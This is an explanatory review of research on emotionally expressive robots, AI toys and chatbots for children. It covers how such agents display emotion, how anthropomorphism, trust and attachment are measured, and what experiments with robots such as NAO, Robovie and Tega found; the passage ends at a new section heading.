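# Emotionally expressive robots and virtual characters for children: attachment, trust, anthropomorphism and the risk of over-attachment

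## What is an affective social agent, and how does it show emotion?

An affective social agent is a robot, toy, screen character or chatbot that displays emotion and responds to the user's emotions. "Affective" here describes outward behaviour, so a robot that lowers its head after losing a game counts as affective whether or not it has any internal state resembling disappointment.

Children meet these agents in four main forms. A social robot is a physical machine built to interact with people through speech, gaze, gesture or facial expression. *Child–Robot Relationship Formation* (van Straten, Peter and Kühne, 2019), a review of 86 studies, includes in its definition that people can relate to and empathise with the robot, which rules out most robot vacuum cleaners. An AI toy is a toy, often a plush animal, that uses a language model (software that produces text by predicting likely next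 words) to hold open-ended conversations. A screen character exists only as a moving figure on a display, such as an animated fox that praises a child's spelling in a tablet game. An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship rather than for tasks.

Researchers call the form in which an agent appears its embodiment. The same software can run in a plush rabbit, a humanoid robot or a phone, so the boundaries between types of agent are loose.

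### From virtual pets to talking toys

People responded emotionally to computer programs before the programs had faces or bodies. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote Eliza, which matched patterns in a typed sentence and used them to reply like a psychotherapist. *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (Turkle, 2007) reports that some of his students wanted to be alone with it. Sherry Turkle, who has studied children and computers at MIT since the 1970s, calls objects designed to draw a user into a relationship "relational artifacts".

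The Tamagotchi, a virtual pet on a tiny screen in a plastic egg, was the first of these to reach children in large numbers. The Japanese company Bandai launched it in 1996. A child fed, cleaned and amused it by pressing buttons, and it died if the child stopped. Furby, a furry robot toy of the late 1990s, babbled in "Furbish" at first and gradually switched to English. Turkle reports that most of the 30 primary-school children who took one home were convinced they had taught it to speak. Sony's robot dog AIBO added legs and sensors to the same idea, at a much higher price.

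Turkle contrasts these products with the teddy bear, which is passive, so the child has to imagine its wishes. With a robotic doll that cries or plays the words "Hug me!", the child instead responds to a demand written by the manufacturer.

Toys that could converse came next. Hello Barbie, which Mattel sold from 2015, used speech recognition to choose among more than 8,000 prerecorded lines (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026, *If My Toy Could Talk*). Vlahos (2015), writing in The New York Times, compared the makers of such toys to Geppetto because they hoped to persuade children that a toy was alive, or at least more than inanimate.

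Laboratories, meanwhile, have mostly used a few robots. The most common is NAO, a 57 cm tall humanoid that appears in 40 of the 86 studies that van Straten and colleagues reviewed. Another is Tega, a small fluffy robot from MIT that researchers have used in learning games with children as young as three. Much of what psychologists know about children and expressive machines therefore concerns robots that few families have owned.

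The newest products run on language models. Xiao and colleagues name Curio's Grok, Grem and Gabbo, FoloToy's plush toys and Haivivi's BubblePal as examples. Curio presents its product as a successor to older toys. Its marketing article *From Tamagotchi to Gabbo* recalls how real a Tamagotchi felt and promises today's children the same feeling "amplified by ten".

### How a scripted robot produces emotion

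Some robots give one fixed response to each event. Others keep an internal state that events raise or lower, and that state shapes everything the robot does. *Adaptive Emotional Expression in Robot-Child Interaction* describes a program of the second kind, which Tielman, Neerincx and colleagues built for the NAO robot to use in a quiz game with 18 Dutch schoolchildren.

The agent's emotional state consists of two numbers, each between −1 and 1. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from calm to excited. Joy has high valence and high arousal, while sadness has low valence and usually low arousal. Psychologists use the same two dimensions to describe human feeling. They are useful to engineers because they let a robot move smoothly from one emotion to another instead of switching between a few fixed ones.

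The program works in a loop. It first takes in information about events in the game and about the child's mood. Designers have given each important event its own valence and arousal, and when the event occurs the robot's numbers move halfway towards those values:

new value = (old value + event value) ÷ 2

When nothing important is happening, the child's mood shifts the robot's numbers in the same way, imitating how moods spread between people. If the child becomes very sad or overexcited, the robot stops following the child's mood and compensates, because a sad child might feel worse if the robot kept getting sadder too.

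The program then turns the arousal and valence values into behaviour. Higher arousal makes the voice louder, higher-pitched and faster, widens the gestures and shifts the eye lights from blue towards red. Higher valence straightens the trunk, and an increase in either value raises the head. Full-body poses, such as two raised arms for happiness, occur only at important events, because a robot that held them all the time could not play a quiz.

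Suppose a robot starts a quiz in a fairly good mood, and its designers have given the event "lost a round" a valence of −0.6 and an arousal of −0.4.

| What happens | Valence | Arousal | What the child sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quiz begins | 0.40 | 0.20 | Head up, lively voice |
| The robot loses a round | −0.10 | −0.10 | A brief sad pose, then a lower head and slower speech |
| It loses another | −0.35 | −0.25 | Trunk and head sink further, voice drops, eyes turn bluer |
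| The child laughs (valence 0.75, arousal 0.55) | 0.20 | 0.15 | Head and trunk rise, voice picks up |

Further losses would bring valence ever closer to −0.6 but never past it. The last row also shows a weakness in the rule, which uses the child's mood but not the reason for it. The robot cheers up even if the child is laughing at its defeat.

In the quiz game, an experimenter did the hardest step, reading the child's face. The experimenter watched each child and clicked on a grid with valence along one axis and arousal along the other. The same experimenter chose the robot's next line from a script, so "Yay! I've won!" always came with the happy pose.

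### How a language-model agent does it

An agent that runs on a language model usually processes conversation through a chain of separate programs. *LLM-based Conversational AI Knowledge Assistant for MyBuddy Humanoid Robot* (2026) describes a typical chain. A detector separates speech from background noise, and a recognition program turns the speech into text. A language model, here a small version of Llama 3.1, writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud.

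The character comes largely from the persona prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives along with the user's words. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) prints one for a spoken AI companion. It describes a "warm, witty" character that is more like a quick-witted friend than a cold machine and openly admits to being an AI. Under its rules, the character cannot claim to have eaten, slept or travelled. It also cannot use phrases such as "welcome back", because that system keeps no record of earlier calls.

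Instructions like these can push an agent towards a relational or a transparent style, and the difference matters for children. In what researchers call a relational style, a chatbot claims to care about the user and be committed to them, as in "I am here for you". A chatbot with a transparent style is also supportive, but says openly that it is not human and has no feelings. The prompt in *An LLM Is All You Need* combines a friend's warmth with openness about being a machine.

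Many products keep a memory between conversations, commonly as short written notes that the software adds to the model's instructions when they seem relevant. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) includes a profile of an eleven-year-old called Kira, with personality scores, sample lines of dialogue and several such notes. In one note, Kira wondered whether animals dream and imagined a pirate adventure for her cat. If the software adds that note to the instructions a week later, the model can ask about the cat, which may look to a child very much like a friend remembering.

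ToyTalk, the classroom system that Xiao and colleagues built, shows how the parts combine. Children aged seven to nine answered questions about their toy, such as what its job was and how it should behave. The software put their answers in the prompt, added the recent conversation and any relevant passages from stored documents, and sent all of this to the model with each new message. The children set the pitch, speed and volume of the toy's voice separately.

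An agent built on a language model can express emotion without a valence or arousal score, mostly through its wording. If a child says that her hamster has died, the model produces a sympathetic sentence because such sentences tend to follow similar news in its training text, and because its prompt calls for kindness. An agent that works from a transcript also loses information, since "I'm fine" reads the same whether the child said it brightly or through tears. The agent's voice may likewise fail to reflect the emotion in its reply. Some designers add rules to compensate. The MyBuddy robot, for example, gives emotionally coloured spoken answers to a few keywords, including "love" and "bye".

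Language models made children's conversations with characters open-ended, personal and harder to predict. Hello Barbie could only steer a child back to one of its 8,000 recorded lines. With a language model, the conversation can go beyond recorded lines, and names, pets and past stories can come up again in later replies. A parent could in principle have read all of Barbie's lines before buying the doll, but nobody can check in advance everything a language model might produce. Xiao and colleagues point out that a model may add traits to a character that nobody specified, interpret an instruction oddly or fail to sustain a trait that a child expects to last.

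That unpredictability also makes research harder. In an experiment with a scripted robot, every child hears nearly the same words, so the experimenter knows what the children were responding to. But two children with the same AI toy may have very different conversations. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal from the older results about how children respond to posture, voice and fixed phrases, but much less about how they respond to months of improvised talk.

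### What researchers measure

Anthropomorphism means attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. A common measure for children is a twelve-question form by Severson and Lemm, which the HRI Scale Database's *IDAQ-CF* (2025) reproduces. Four of the questions are about technology: whether a car does things on purpose, whether a TV has feelings, whether a robot knows what it is and whether a computer thinks for itself. The rest are similar questions about nature and animals. The child answers with a thumb-up or thumb-down card and, after a yes, points to one of three bars of increasing height to show how much. Each answer scores from 0 to 3. The form measures a child's general tendency to see minds in things, not what the child thinks of a particular robot. *The 6-item specific object anthropomorphism scale* offers a newer alternative for children and adults,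 and its developers consider some of the older questions too complex for children.

Closeness is a child's reported feeling of friendship or intimacy with an agent. Van Straten, Kühne and colleagues (2020), in *Closeness, trust, and perceived social support in child-robot relationship formation*, tested a five-item scale with 87 Dutch children aged 7 to 11. Children rated statements such as "Nao is a friend" and "Nao and I are a good match" on five bars of rising height. The team avoided smiley faces, which might hint at the answer an adult would like. Even so, studies of this kind often have a ceiling effect, where children like nearly every robot they meet and rate them all so highly that the scale cannot show which one they prefer.

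Trust has two parts. Social trust is the belief that an agent means well, keeps promises and can be told secrets. Competence trust is the belief that it is accurate and reliable. A child may have one without the other, such as when they trust a kind friend but not the friend's spelling. *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* (Stower, Calvo-Barajas et al., 2021) found that researchers measure social trust by asking children whether a robot could keep a secret, or by recording how much a child reveals to it. For competence trust, they often use a naming game. One agent names familiar objects correctly while another names them wrongly, for example by calling a cup a ball. Both then give different names to an object the child has never seen, and the child decides which name to accept.

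Attachment means more than closeness. It is a bond in which a child seeks to be near a figure, turns to it in distress, relies on its support to explore and suffers when it is gone. Liking a robot during twenty minutes in a school library is not evidence of such a bond. The best evidence would be behaviour over weeks, especially during distress or separation. Turkle describes a suggestive case in which most of the children whose Furbies broke refused a replacement and wanted their own one "cured". Questionnaires also exist, but *Children and social robots*, by de Jong, van Straten and colleagues, lists attachment among the concepts that need a standard questionnaire.

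A parasocial relationship is a one-sided emotional bond with a media character or public figure, such as a four-year-old's love for a cartoon pig. To study these bonds in young children, researchers mostly rely on parents to report whether the child treats the character as a friend, thinks it has needs or finds comfort in it. Over-attachment means a bond with an agent that displaces people, is hard to stop or causes marked distress when interrupted, so a high closeness score is not evidence of it.

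### Reading the experiments

Most of the stronger studies compare groups of children. With random assignment, chance decides which children meet the expressive robot and which meet a plain one, so that the most sociable children do not all end up in one group. An effect size measures how much the groups' results differ. The usual one, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual children vary. If one group averages 4.2 on a closeness scale and the other 3.8, with a standard deviation of 0.8, then *d* is 0.5.

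Few studies in this field have enough children to detect small effects reliably. The median study in the review by van Straten and colleagues had 27 children. Stower and colleagues calculated an average effect of 0.18 for social trust, which would take 491 children in each group to detect reliably. The between-group comparisons in their collection averaged 34 children, which gave them about an 11% chance of finding such an effect, so a null result from a study that size provides almost no information.

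In a "Wizard of Oz" study, an experimenter secretly chooses the robot's words or movements while the child believes that it acts by itself. Van Straten and colleagues counted 53 of the 86 studies that worked wholly or partly this way. The method lets psychologists study robots that engineers cannot yet build, but the tact and timing that children respond to may be the experimenter's.

Children's answers need the same caution, especially before the age of five. *Do young children always say yes to yes-no questions?* (2003) reports that two-year-olds consistently tend to say yes, while four- and five-year-olds tend to say no when they cannot understand the question. In *Three- and 4-year-old children's response tendencies to various interviewers* (2013), Okanda, Kanda and colleagues asked 115 Japanese preschoolers simple questions about objects such as an apple and a shoe horn. The three-year-olds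 tended to say yes even when the interviewer was a robot on video, while the four-year-olds did so only with an adult in the room. Okanda and colleagues attribute the younger children's answers to impulse and the older children's to social pressure.

Rewording the question has limited benefit. *Interviewing preschoolers* (Mehrani and Peterson, 2017) found that 177 Iranian children aged two to six tended to answer in the direction the question suggested. *Cake or broccoli?* reports that young children who are offered a choice tend to pick the option they heard last. A three-year-old who says that a robot has feelings may therefore believe it, or may just be saying yes. To check, researchers can ask the same child whether a shoe has feelings, reverse the wording, or watch what the child does when somebody shuts the robot in a cupboard.

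## Do children believe that these agents think and feel?

Many children say that a robot or chatbot can think, and somewhat fewer say that it can feel. These answers become less common between the preschool years and adolescence, although in one experiment more than 40% of 15-year-olds still said that a robot had feelings. It is harder to tell what children mean by these answers. They may sincerely believe that the robot feels, may be playing along as they would with a doll, or may see it as something between a living thing and an object.

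### How the answers change with age

In *Preschoolers’ anthropomorphizing of robots*, Goldman, Baumann and Poulin-Dubois (2023) tested 44 three-year-olds and 45 five-year-olds in the United States and Canada over video calls. Each child saw an unfamiliar animal such as a tapir, an unfamiliar artifact such as an espresso maker, and two robots. One robot was the humanoid NAO, and the other was Dash, a light-blue machine that rolls along the floor and has a round body and a single eye. The children watched each robot for about eight seconds as it moved towards a ball or away from it. The direction of movement made no clear difference to their answers.

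The experimenter then asked four yes-or-no questions about each item: whether it could talk, whether it had feelings "like you do", whether it could think and whether it was alive. Each yes counted as one point, so scores ran from 0 to 4.

| Average score | Animal | NAO | Dash | Artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-year-olds | 2.18 | 2.21 | 2.18 | 1.71 |
| 5-year-olds | 2.91 | 1.93 | 1.42 | 0.47 |

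A child who understood the questions would score about 3 for an animal, which feels, thinks and lives but does not talk, and 0 for an espresso maker. The five-year-olds came close to both scores, but their score for NAO did not differ significantly from 2, the average expected from guessing ("at chance"). The three-year-olds' scores for all four items were also at chance.

A group of children can average 2, the chance score, without guessing. This would happen if half of them said yes to everything and the other half said no, or if every child firmly believed that robots talk and think but do not feel or live. Random guessing on four yes-or-no questions would give a standard deviation of 1. The three-year-olds' standard deviations ranged from 1.3 to 1.6, so some of them probably leaned towards yes and others towards no, about espresso makers as much as about robots. That fits young children's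 tendency to answer yes or no regardless of the question better than it fits any theory about machines. The five-year-olds' scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 for NAO, but only 0.8 for animals and 0.7 for artifacts, so they could evidently answer such questions but disagreed with each other about the robot.

When the experimenter asked only whether each thing was alive, 73% of the three-year-olds said that the animal was, which is well above chance. The five-year-olds scored Dash reliably below chance and NAO at chance, but Goldman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two robots, so their results do not establish that a human shape matters at this age.

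In a second task, the children chose whether a biological part, such as a heart, or a mechanical part, such as gears, belonged inside each pictured item. In four tries, the five-year-olds chose the mechanical part 3.16 times on average for NAO and 3.27 times for Dash, nearly as often as for artifacts (3.38). The three-year-olds chose the two parts about equally often for both robots, though they did better than chance with animals and artifacts. Scores on the two tasks were unrelated for NAO, so children who knew that it was mechanical inside were apparently no less likely to say that it could think.

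Other preschool studies found a clearer age difference. *Between living and nonliving* (2019) reports that three-year-olds attributed more psychological properties to humanoid robots than four- and five-year-olds did, and that children attributed more to robots that responded to them. Goldman and colleagues, however, describe an earlier study in which three-year-olds attributed fewer biological properties to Kirobo, a humanoid robot, after talking with it than before.

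Manzi, Peretti and colleagues (2020), in *A Robot Is Not Worth Another*, studied the trend in primary-school children. They analysed the answers of 144 Italian children aged five, seven and nine, who each judged a picture of a person and a picture of either NAO or Robovie. Robovie, a Japanese robot, looks more mechanical than NAO because it has wheels instead of legs and its arms have no hands. The questionnaire had five yes-or-no questions on each of five topics, which were perceiving, feeling, wanting, imagining and knowing. On average, the children gave the person 4.6 out of 5 per topic and the robots 2.7.

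Five-year-olds attributed more mental states to the robots than the older children did. A tendency to answer yes to every question cannot explain this, because they attributed slightly fewer to the person. Manzi and colleagues explain it by animism, the tendency to treat objects as conscious, which the psychologist Jean Piaget described in 1929 as typical of children under about six.

Older children distinguished more sharply between the robots, rating NAO above Robovie for most kinds of mental state, though not for imagination. The five-year-olds did so only for perceiving and knowing. Against the general trend, five-year-olds attributed less emotion to NAO than older children did, because they were less inclined to think that it could be angry, sad or afraid. Manzi and colleagues suggest that they saw it as a "good" playmate. However, the children were judging pictures, and they might have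 answered differently if they had seen a robot sulk after losing a game.

### Why a machine can seem to have a mind

A standard explanation is the three-part theory of anthropomorphism that the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published in 2007. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) uses it to organise a review of 35 studies.

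According to the theory, people use their detailed knowledge of their own minds to interpret unfamiliar things. Epley and his co-authors call this *elicited agent knowledge*, and a face or a voice brings it to mind more readily. People also want to understand and predict what is around them, which Epley and his co-authors call *effectance motivation*. When a toy stops answering, for example, "It's tired" is a handy explanation. The third factor, *sociality motivation*, is the need for company, which makes people who lack human contact more likely to treat a machine as a companion.

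This suggests that young children would anthropomorphize a good deal, since they know much more about people than about machines. The preference for NAO over Robovie fits the claim about existing knowledge. So does a finding in *Theory of AI Mind*, which used a variant of the false-belief task. This task tests whether someone understands that another person can believe something untrue. Adults understood that two conversational devices, unlike two people, might share the same "beliefs", but children aged three to eight treated the devices like two people with separate minds.

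Children also try to explain odd behaviour by chatbots. Jayathilake and Ma found 12 studies in which children explained a breakdown in human terms, for instance by saying a silent chatbot was hungry, scared or dead.

The evidence is weakest for the idea that social need leads children to see minds in these agents. Jayathilake and Ma list 16 studies in which a chatbot's friendly manner seemed to meet a child's need for connection, but they matched the chatbots' features to the theory after reading the studies. Their list does not show that lonely children see more mind in a chatbot than other children do. The experiments with NAO and Dash and with NAO and Robovie did not measure loneliness.

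Jayathilake and Ma also extend the theory by proposing that conversation alone may be enough to make children treat a character as if it had a mind. In ten of the studies they reviewed, children did this with plainly non-human characters, including an emu, a tree and a lagoon. If they are right, giving a chatbot a machine-like face would do little to discourage children from anthropomorphising it. The idea is plausible, but most of the studies were short, and few included children under six. A firm test would give children the same conversation with and without a face, a voice or a name.

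Children may rate a talking character highly, as a small experiment shows. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) had 23 American children aged five and six make up stories with Fluffo, an animated red panda that ran on the language model GPT-4. A researcher checked each reply before the software spoke it. Afterwards the children answered the questionnaire that Manzi and colleagues had used, once about Fluffo and once about their parent.

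| Average score out of 5 | Fluffo | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Feeling | 3.57 | 4.86 |
| Imagining | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Knowing | 4.44 | 4.85 |

All of Fluffo's scores are well above the 2.7 that the Italian children gave to pictures of robots. The comparison is loose because the Italian average includes nine-year-olds, and because Fluffo had greeted each child by name and responded to their stories. Kim and colleagues also had no comparison object, such as a shoe, so it is unclear how many of the yes answers came from children who say yes to most things.

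Even so, children of this age do not confuse a chatbot with a person. In *What makes children perceive or not perceive minds in generative AI?*, Xu, Thomas and colleagues (2025) had 119 children aged four to eight make up stories with a person in the room, or with an AI or a hidden person speaking through a loudspeaker. The children perceived the AI and the visible person as clearly different and communicated with them differently.

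### What children think a robot deserves

A being that can suffer seems to have some claim on how others treat it, which psychologists call moral standing. Asking children whether a robot has moral standing is another way to find out how seriously they take its feelings.

Early evidence came from studies of AIBO, Sony's robot dog. *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) summarises four of them. One compared how preschoolers treated AIBO and a stuffed dog, and another observed children with autism. In the third, which compared AIBO with a live dog, 76% of the children granted moral standing to AIBO and 86% granted it to the live dog. The fourth analysed more than 3,000 posts in online forums, presumably by adult owners. Of those posts, 75% described AIBO as a technology and 60% attributed mental states to it, but only 12% gave it moral standing.

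The children's figure is hard to interpret because two of the five questions behind it were about whether it would be OK to throw AIBO in the garbage or to destroy it. AIBO cost about $1,500, and a child might well object to destroying an expensive computer without believing that the computer would mind.

Kahn and colleagues designed the Robovie experiment to get past this problem. Ninety children in Seattle, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15, spent 15 minutes with the robot, which a hidden operator controlled. Robovie greeted them by name, told them about the coral in an aquarium, asked for a hug and played a guessing game. Then a second experimenter interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into the closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair because it had not had enough chances to guess. When the experimenter replied that Robovie was just a robot, it said this hurt its feelings. As it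 went into the closet, it said it was scared of being alone in the dark.

An interview of about 50 minutes followed.

| Children who said that... | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie is intelligent | 93% | 73% | 70% | 79% |
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| Robovie can be sad | 70% | 73% | 46% | 64% |
| it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
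| Robovie was right that ending its turn was unfair | 90% | 100% | 73% | 88% |
| Robovie should get paid for teaching all day | 50% | 50% | 24% | 42% |
| Robovie should have a vote in presidential elections | 53% | 27% | 20% | 33% |

The children placed Robovie somewhere between a person and a thing. Nearly all of them (98%) said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet, and all of them said it would be fine to put a broom there. Only 14% thought that nobody could own Robovie, and only 11% thought that nobody could sell it.

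Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test. To count as reasoning morally about the closet, a child had to say that it was wrong and would still be wrong in a country where everyone did it, and give a reason based on fairness or Robovie's welfare. By that standard, 31% of children reasoned morally about Robovie, compared with 74% about a person.

On the three overall scales (mental, social and moral), the 9- and 12-year-olds did not differ significantly, but the 15-year-olds scored lower. Kahn and colleagues conclude that more than half of the 15-year-olds still saw Robovie as a mental, social and partly moral being, which is generous, since fewer than half of them said that it had feelings or could be sad. The study also had no comparison group in which Robovie did not protest, so it cannot show how many children would have attributed feelings to a robot that did not claim to have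 them.

Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025) used simpler stories with 415 children and 156 adults in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*. In one experiment, 116 children aged 4 to 13 heard about a boy who pushed Drew to the ground or called him a mean name. Some heard that Drew was a boy, others that he was a robot and others that he was a toy bear. The children rated how much *agency* (abilities such as planning and remembering) and *experience* (states such as fear, hunger and happiness) Drew had.

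On a scale from 0 to 3, the children rated the robot's agency at 2.19, almost the same as the boy's 2.26. They rated its experience, or capacity to feel, at 1.75, between the boy's 2.50 and the bear's 1.25. Adults gave the robot 1.79 for agency but only 0.34 for experience. The willingness to say that a robot feels therefore changes most with age. In a further experiment with 148 children aged 5 to 10, this willingness already declined during childhood. The children who attributed less experience to a character also tended to find pushing or insulting it more acceptable.

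However, children can care about how a machine is treated without believing that it feels. In a 2025 conference paper, Tianjiao Zhang, Ying Xu and colleagues describe 80 children aged four to eight who made up stories with either a person or an AI. The children said they should treat both well, but their reasons for the person were about needs and feelings, while their reasons for the AI were mostly about keeping it working. A child who says not to hit a robot may therefore be worried about hurting it or about breaking it.

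### Belief, pretence or a new category

These answers have three main interpretations, which lead to different predictions. Children who sincerely believe that a robot feels should deny that they are pretending, and should sometimes give something up for its sake. Children who are pretending should admit it when asked, and should lose interest in the robot's welfare once they have to give something up for it. Children who see robots as a new category should resist choosing between living and non-living, and should consistently give robots a mixture of properties, such as being able to think but not get hungry.

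The best-known argument that people are pretending when they engage with robots comes from the psychologist Herbert Clark, whose 2008 lecture Kahn and colleagues discuss. Clark argued that robots draw people into a scripted or make-believe exchange, much as a theatre audience can grieve for a king on stage without believing the actor is a king.

Kahn and colleagues reply that the children kept to their views through a long interview that sometimes challenged them, and that their behaviour matched their words. Neither point is decisive, because children can keep up a game for an hour, and the interviewer kept asking serious questions about Robovie's inner life. Their better argument rests on a 2010 dissertation in which Rachel Severson asked children aged 7 and 10 directly whether they had to pretend that various things, including a stuffed dog and a robot dinosaur called Pleo, could feel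 a touch. Children said they were pretending about the stuffed dog, but those who attributed social and moral qualities to Pleo said they were not pretending about it.

Younger children may only be pretending that these agents think and feel. In the experiment with Drew, the children rated the toy bear's injury at 2.04 out of 3. When Reinecke and colleagues counted only yes or no answers, children were as likely to say that the bear had been harmed as the boy or the robot. Many of them may simply have been going along with the story.

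Reinecke and colleagues tested whether children would give up part of a reward for a robot. They gave 151 children aged 5 to 10 four tokens at a time, and the children could trade tokens for a prize or give some to a boy, a robot, a toy bear or a rock. Children who attributed more mental life to a recipient gave it slightly more, which supports the view that they sincerely believed in that mental life. Older children gave less to the robot. But the robot did not receive significantly more than the bear, and some children even gave tokens to the rock. An experimenter was watching, so children may have given partly to appear generous.

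Goldman and colleagues describe a different sharing experiment that offers somewhat better evidence. Children aged four to nine saw videos of NAO and a LEGO robot. One robot told them what made it happy, and the other said it could not feel happy or sad. Children shared more with the robot that expressed feelings, whether that was NAO or the LEGO robot. What they thought the robot could feel therefore affected how much they shared, although children might also share more with a character they liked better.

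Children's behaviour in the Robovie experiment, however, suggests that they doubted that the robot had feelings. More than half later said that it had been wrong to put the robot in the closet, but at most 4% said anything while it was pleading. Contradicting an adult in a laboratory is hard, and some children might have kept quiet for a person too. Kahn and colleagues did not test this by repeating the experiment with a person in the robot's place.

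Brain recordings have not settled whether children believe that these agents think and feel. Kim and colleagues measured blood oxygen at the front of the brain in 18 of the children who met Fluffo. When alone with it, those who most strongly believed that it could see and hear showed more activity in a region that helps people reason about other minds. They showed less when a parent joined in. The session with the parent always came last, so familiarity could explain the drop. People also reason about the minds of fictional characters, so such activity is compatible with both belief and pretence.

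The idea that children place robots in a new category rests mainly on what they say when they can reject both "living" and "not living". Asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14% said yes, 48% said no and 38% would not commit to either answer. One child called it "half living, half not". Kahn and colleagues compare the question to asking whether an orange object is red or yellow. Severson and Carlson (2010), in *Behaving as or behaving as if?*, also consider whether robots form a new category in children's thinking. Mixed responses in the other experiments fit this idea. Five-year-olds said NAO had gears but were divided over whether it had a mind, and children in another study rated a robot as close to a boy in its ability to plan but not in its ability to feel.

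A child who answers "in between" may also be politely saying "I don't know". If the child does see "in between" as a real category, one who says that a robot thinks but cannot be hungry should say the same a month later and about a new robot of the same kind. An uncertain child would be more likely to change the answer.

Similarly, in eight of the chatbot studies that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed, children knew that a chatbot was a computer program but still treated it as a social being. A child might say that humans had programmed it and then ask what its favourite colour was. Jayathilake and Ma call this "dual consciousness" and interpret it as a willing suspension of disbelief, which is close to pretence. But a child can also believe, without contradiction, that people built a machine that has feelings.

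The evidence fits the view that school-age children are unsure whether a robot thinks and feels better than the view that they are purely pretending or firmly convinced. They deny pretending, and their ideas about a robot's mind slightly affect what they give it, but few of them speak up for the robot. A stronger test would let children act in private and have them give up something they value, for example minutes of their own playtime to let a robot, a person or a toy bear out of a closet.

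## Does emotional expression change how children respond to a robot?

Emotional expression seems to change how children behave with a robot more than what they say about it afterwards. In small experiments, children smiled and laughed more with an expressive robot, or copied more of its phrases when they retold its story. They usually liked an unexpressive robot just as much, and there is no good evidence that they learned fewer words from it. In a larger experiment, children felt closer to a robot that said it was scared and asked for help than to one that only said it was scared.

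A child can respond to emotional displays without being sure that the robot feels anything. Researchers measure this response by comparing an expressive robot with a plain one that plays the same game and says much the same words. The comparison is rarely perfect, because an expressive robot also tends to move more and speak in a more varied voice, and children may be responding to those differences.

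### Livelier children, similar ratings

The quiz experiment by Tielman and colleagues used two identical NAO robots, Charlie and Robin, which wore different shirts so children could tell them apart. One ran the program that adjusts a robot's valence and arousal. The other only swayed its hips and moved its arms slightly at random. All 18 children, aged about nine, played a ten-minute quiz with each robot, and half met the expressive one first.

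Because of the ceiling effect in the questionnaires, the team also filmed the sessions and counted smiles, laughs, frowns, sighs and excited bouncing. Stronger reactions such as laughter counted double. The children's average score was 33.6 with the expressive robot and 29.1 with the other, a difference of about 16%. Subtracting negative reactions from positive ones gave scores of 29.2 and 24.9. Tielman and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction and are easier to pass, but both results would also have narrowly passed a two-tailed test.

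An experimenter scored the videos, and a second person checked the scores for only two of the children. The expressive robot also gestured, changed its voice and adapted to the child's mood, so we can't tell which of these made the children livelier. Some children may have just found it funny when a small robot threw its arms in the air.

In Tielman and colleagues' study, children rated both the expressive and the unexpressive robot very highly, with no significant difference in fun, acceptance, empathy, trust or emotion. The questionnaires therefore do not support the researchers' conclusion that the children enjoyed the expressive robot more. When asked to choose between the two, more children picked the expressive robot for empathy, emotion and overall preference, while more picked the unexpressive one for acceptance and trust. None of these differences was significant either. Each was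 based on a single question, and even if all 18 children answered, at least 14 would have to choose the same robot for the difference to be significant.

In explaining their answers about trust, many children said that the unexpressive robot was easier to understand, probably because the pitch of its voice stayed constant. Of the nine children who mentioned this, eight preferred that robot overall. Of the 13 who mentioned emotion, ten preferred the expressive one. One girl said of it, "She showed her feelings and because of this I felt a stronger friendship." An expressive voice may therefore make a robot more appealing to some children but harder for others to follow.

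### What an expressive voice does for a story

In *Flat vs. Expressive Storytelling*, Kory Westlund, Jeong and colleagues (2017) varied only the expressiveness of a robot's voice. Forty-five children, mostly aged four to six, listened to the furry robot Tega tell a story about a boy and his lost frog while a tablet showed the pictures. An actress recorded every line twice, once expressively and once imitating a flat computer voice, and the children were randomly assigned to hear one of the two recordings. Tega made the same movements in both conditions. Because the same actress recorded both versions, differences in pronunciation could not affect the results.

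The "expressive" and "flat" robots were more alike than those labels suggest. Forty adults who watched videos of the robot rated the expressive voice as much more emotional (3.85 out of 5, against 2.15 for the flat voice), but rated the two robots about equally expressive overall. Even the flat-voiced Tega bounced, leaned and changed its facial expression.

| Measure | Expressive voice | Flat voice |
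|---|---|---|
| New words recognised, out of 6 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Attention, from head direction (0–100) | 82.4 | 83.0 |
| Facial activity (0–100) | 24.5 | 16.6 |
| Phrases shared with the robot's story, same day | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| Phrases shared, 4–6 weeks later | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Length of retelling, 4–6 weeks later | 169 words | 125 words |

Only the differences in the last four rows are significant. The voice also did not affect how much the children said they liked Tega or thought it had helped them learn the story. The typical answer to both questions was 5 out of 5, a clear ceiling effect.

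Kory Westlund and colleagues use "engagement" to mean facial activity, which software measured by adding up movements of the child's face, such as smiles, raised brows and pressed lips. It is reasonable to take a high score as a sign of interest, but children also tend to copy the expressions of people they listen to, and may do the same when they hear a lively voice.

The most striking result came from the later retelling, when a puppet that claimed to have forgotten most of the story asked the children to tell it again. Among the 29 children with usable recordings from both days, the retellings of those who had heard the flat voice fell from 211 words to 125, while those of the expressive-voice group went from 173 to 169. Part of the flat group's larger drop may come from an unusually talkative start. However, the flat group also had more native English speakers (eight of 14, compared with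 four of 15), which should have helped it.

All of these differences are statistically fragile. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if the voice had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. When Kory Westlund and colleagues compared the full groups directly, the significant results had p-values between roughly 0.03 and 0.05. They made many comparisons in what they describe as an exploratory study, and some such results will occur by chance. It is still plausible that children took in the story and the new words from either voice, but used more of the robot's language afterwards if it had told the story with feeling.

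### A smile as an instruction

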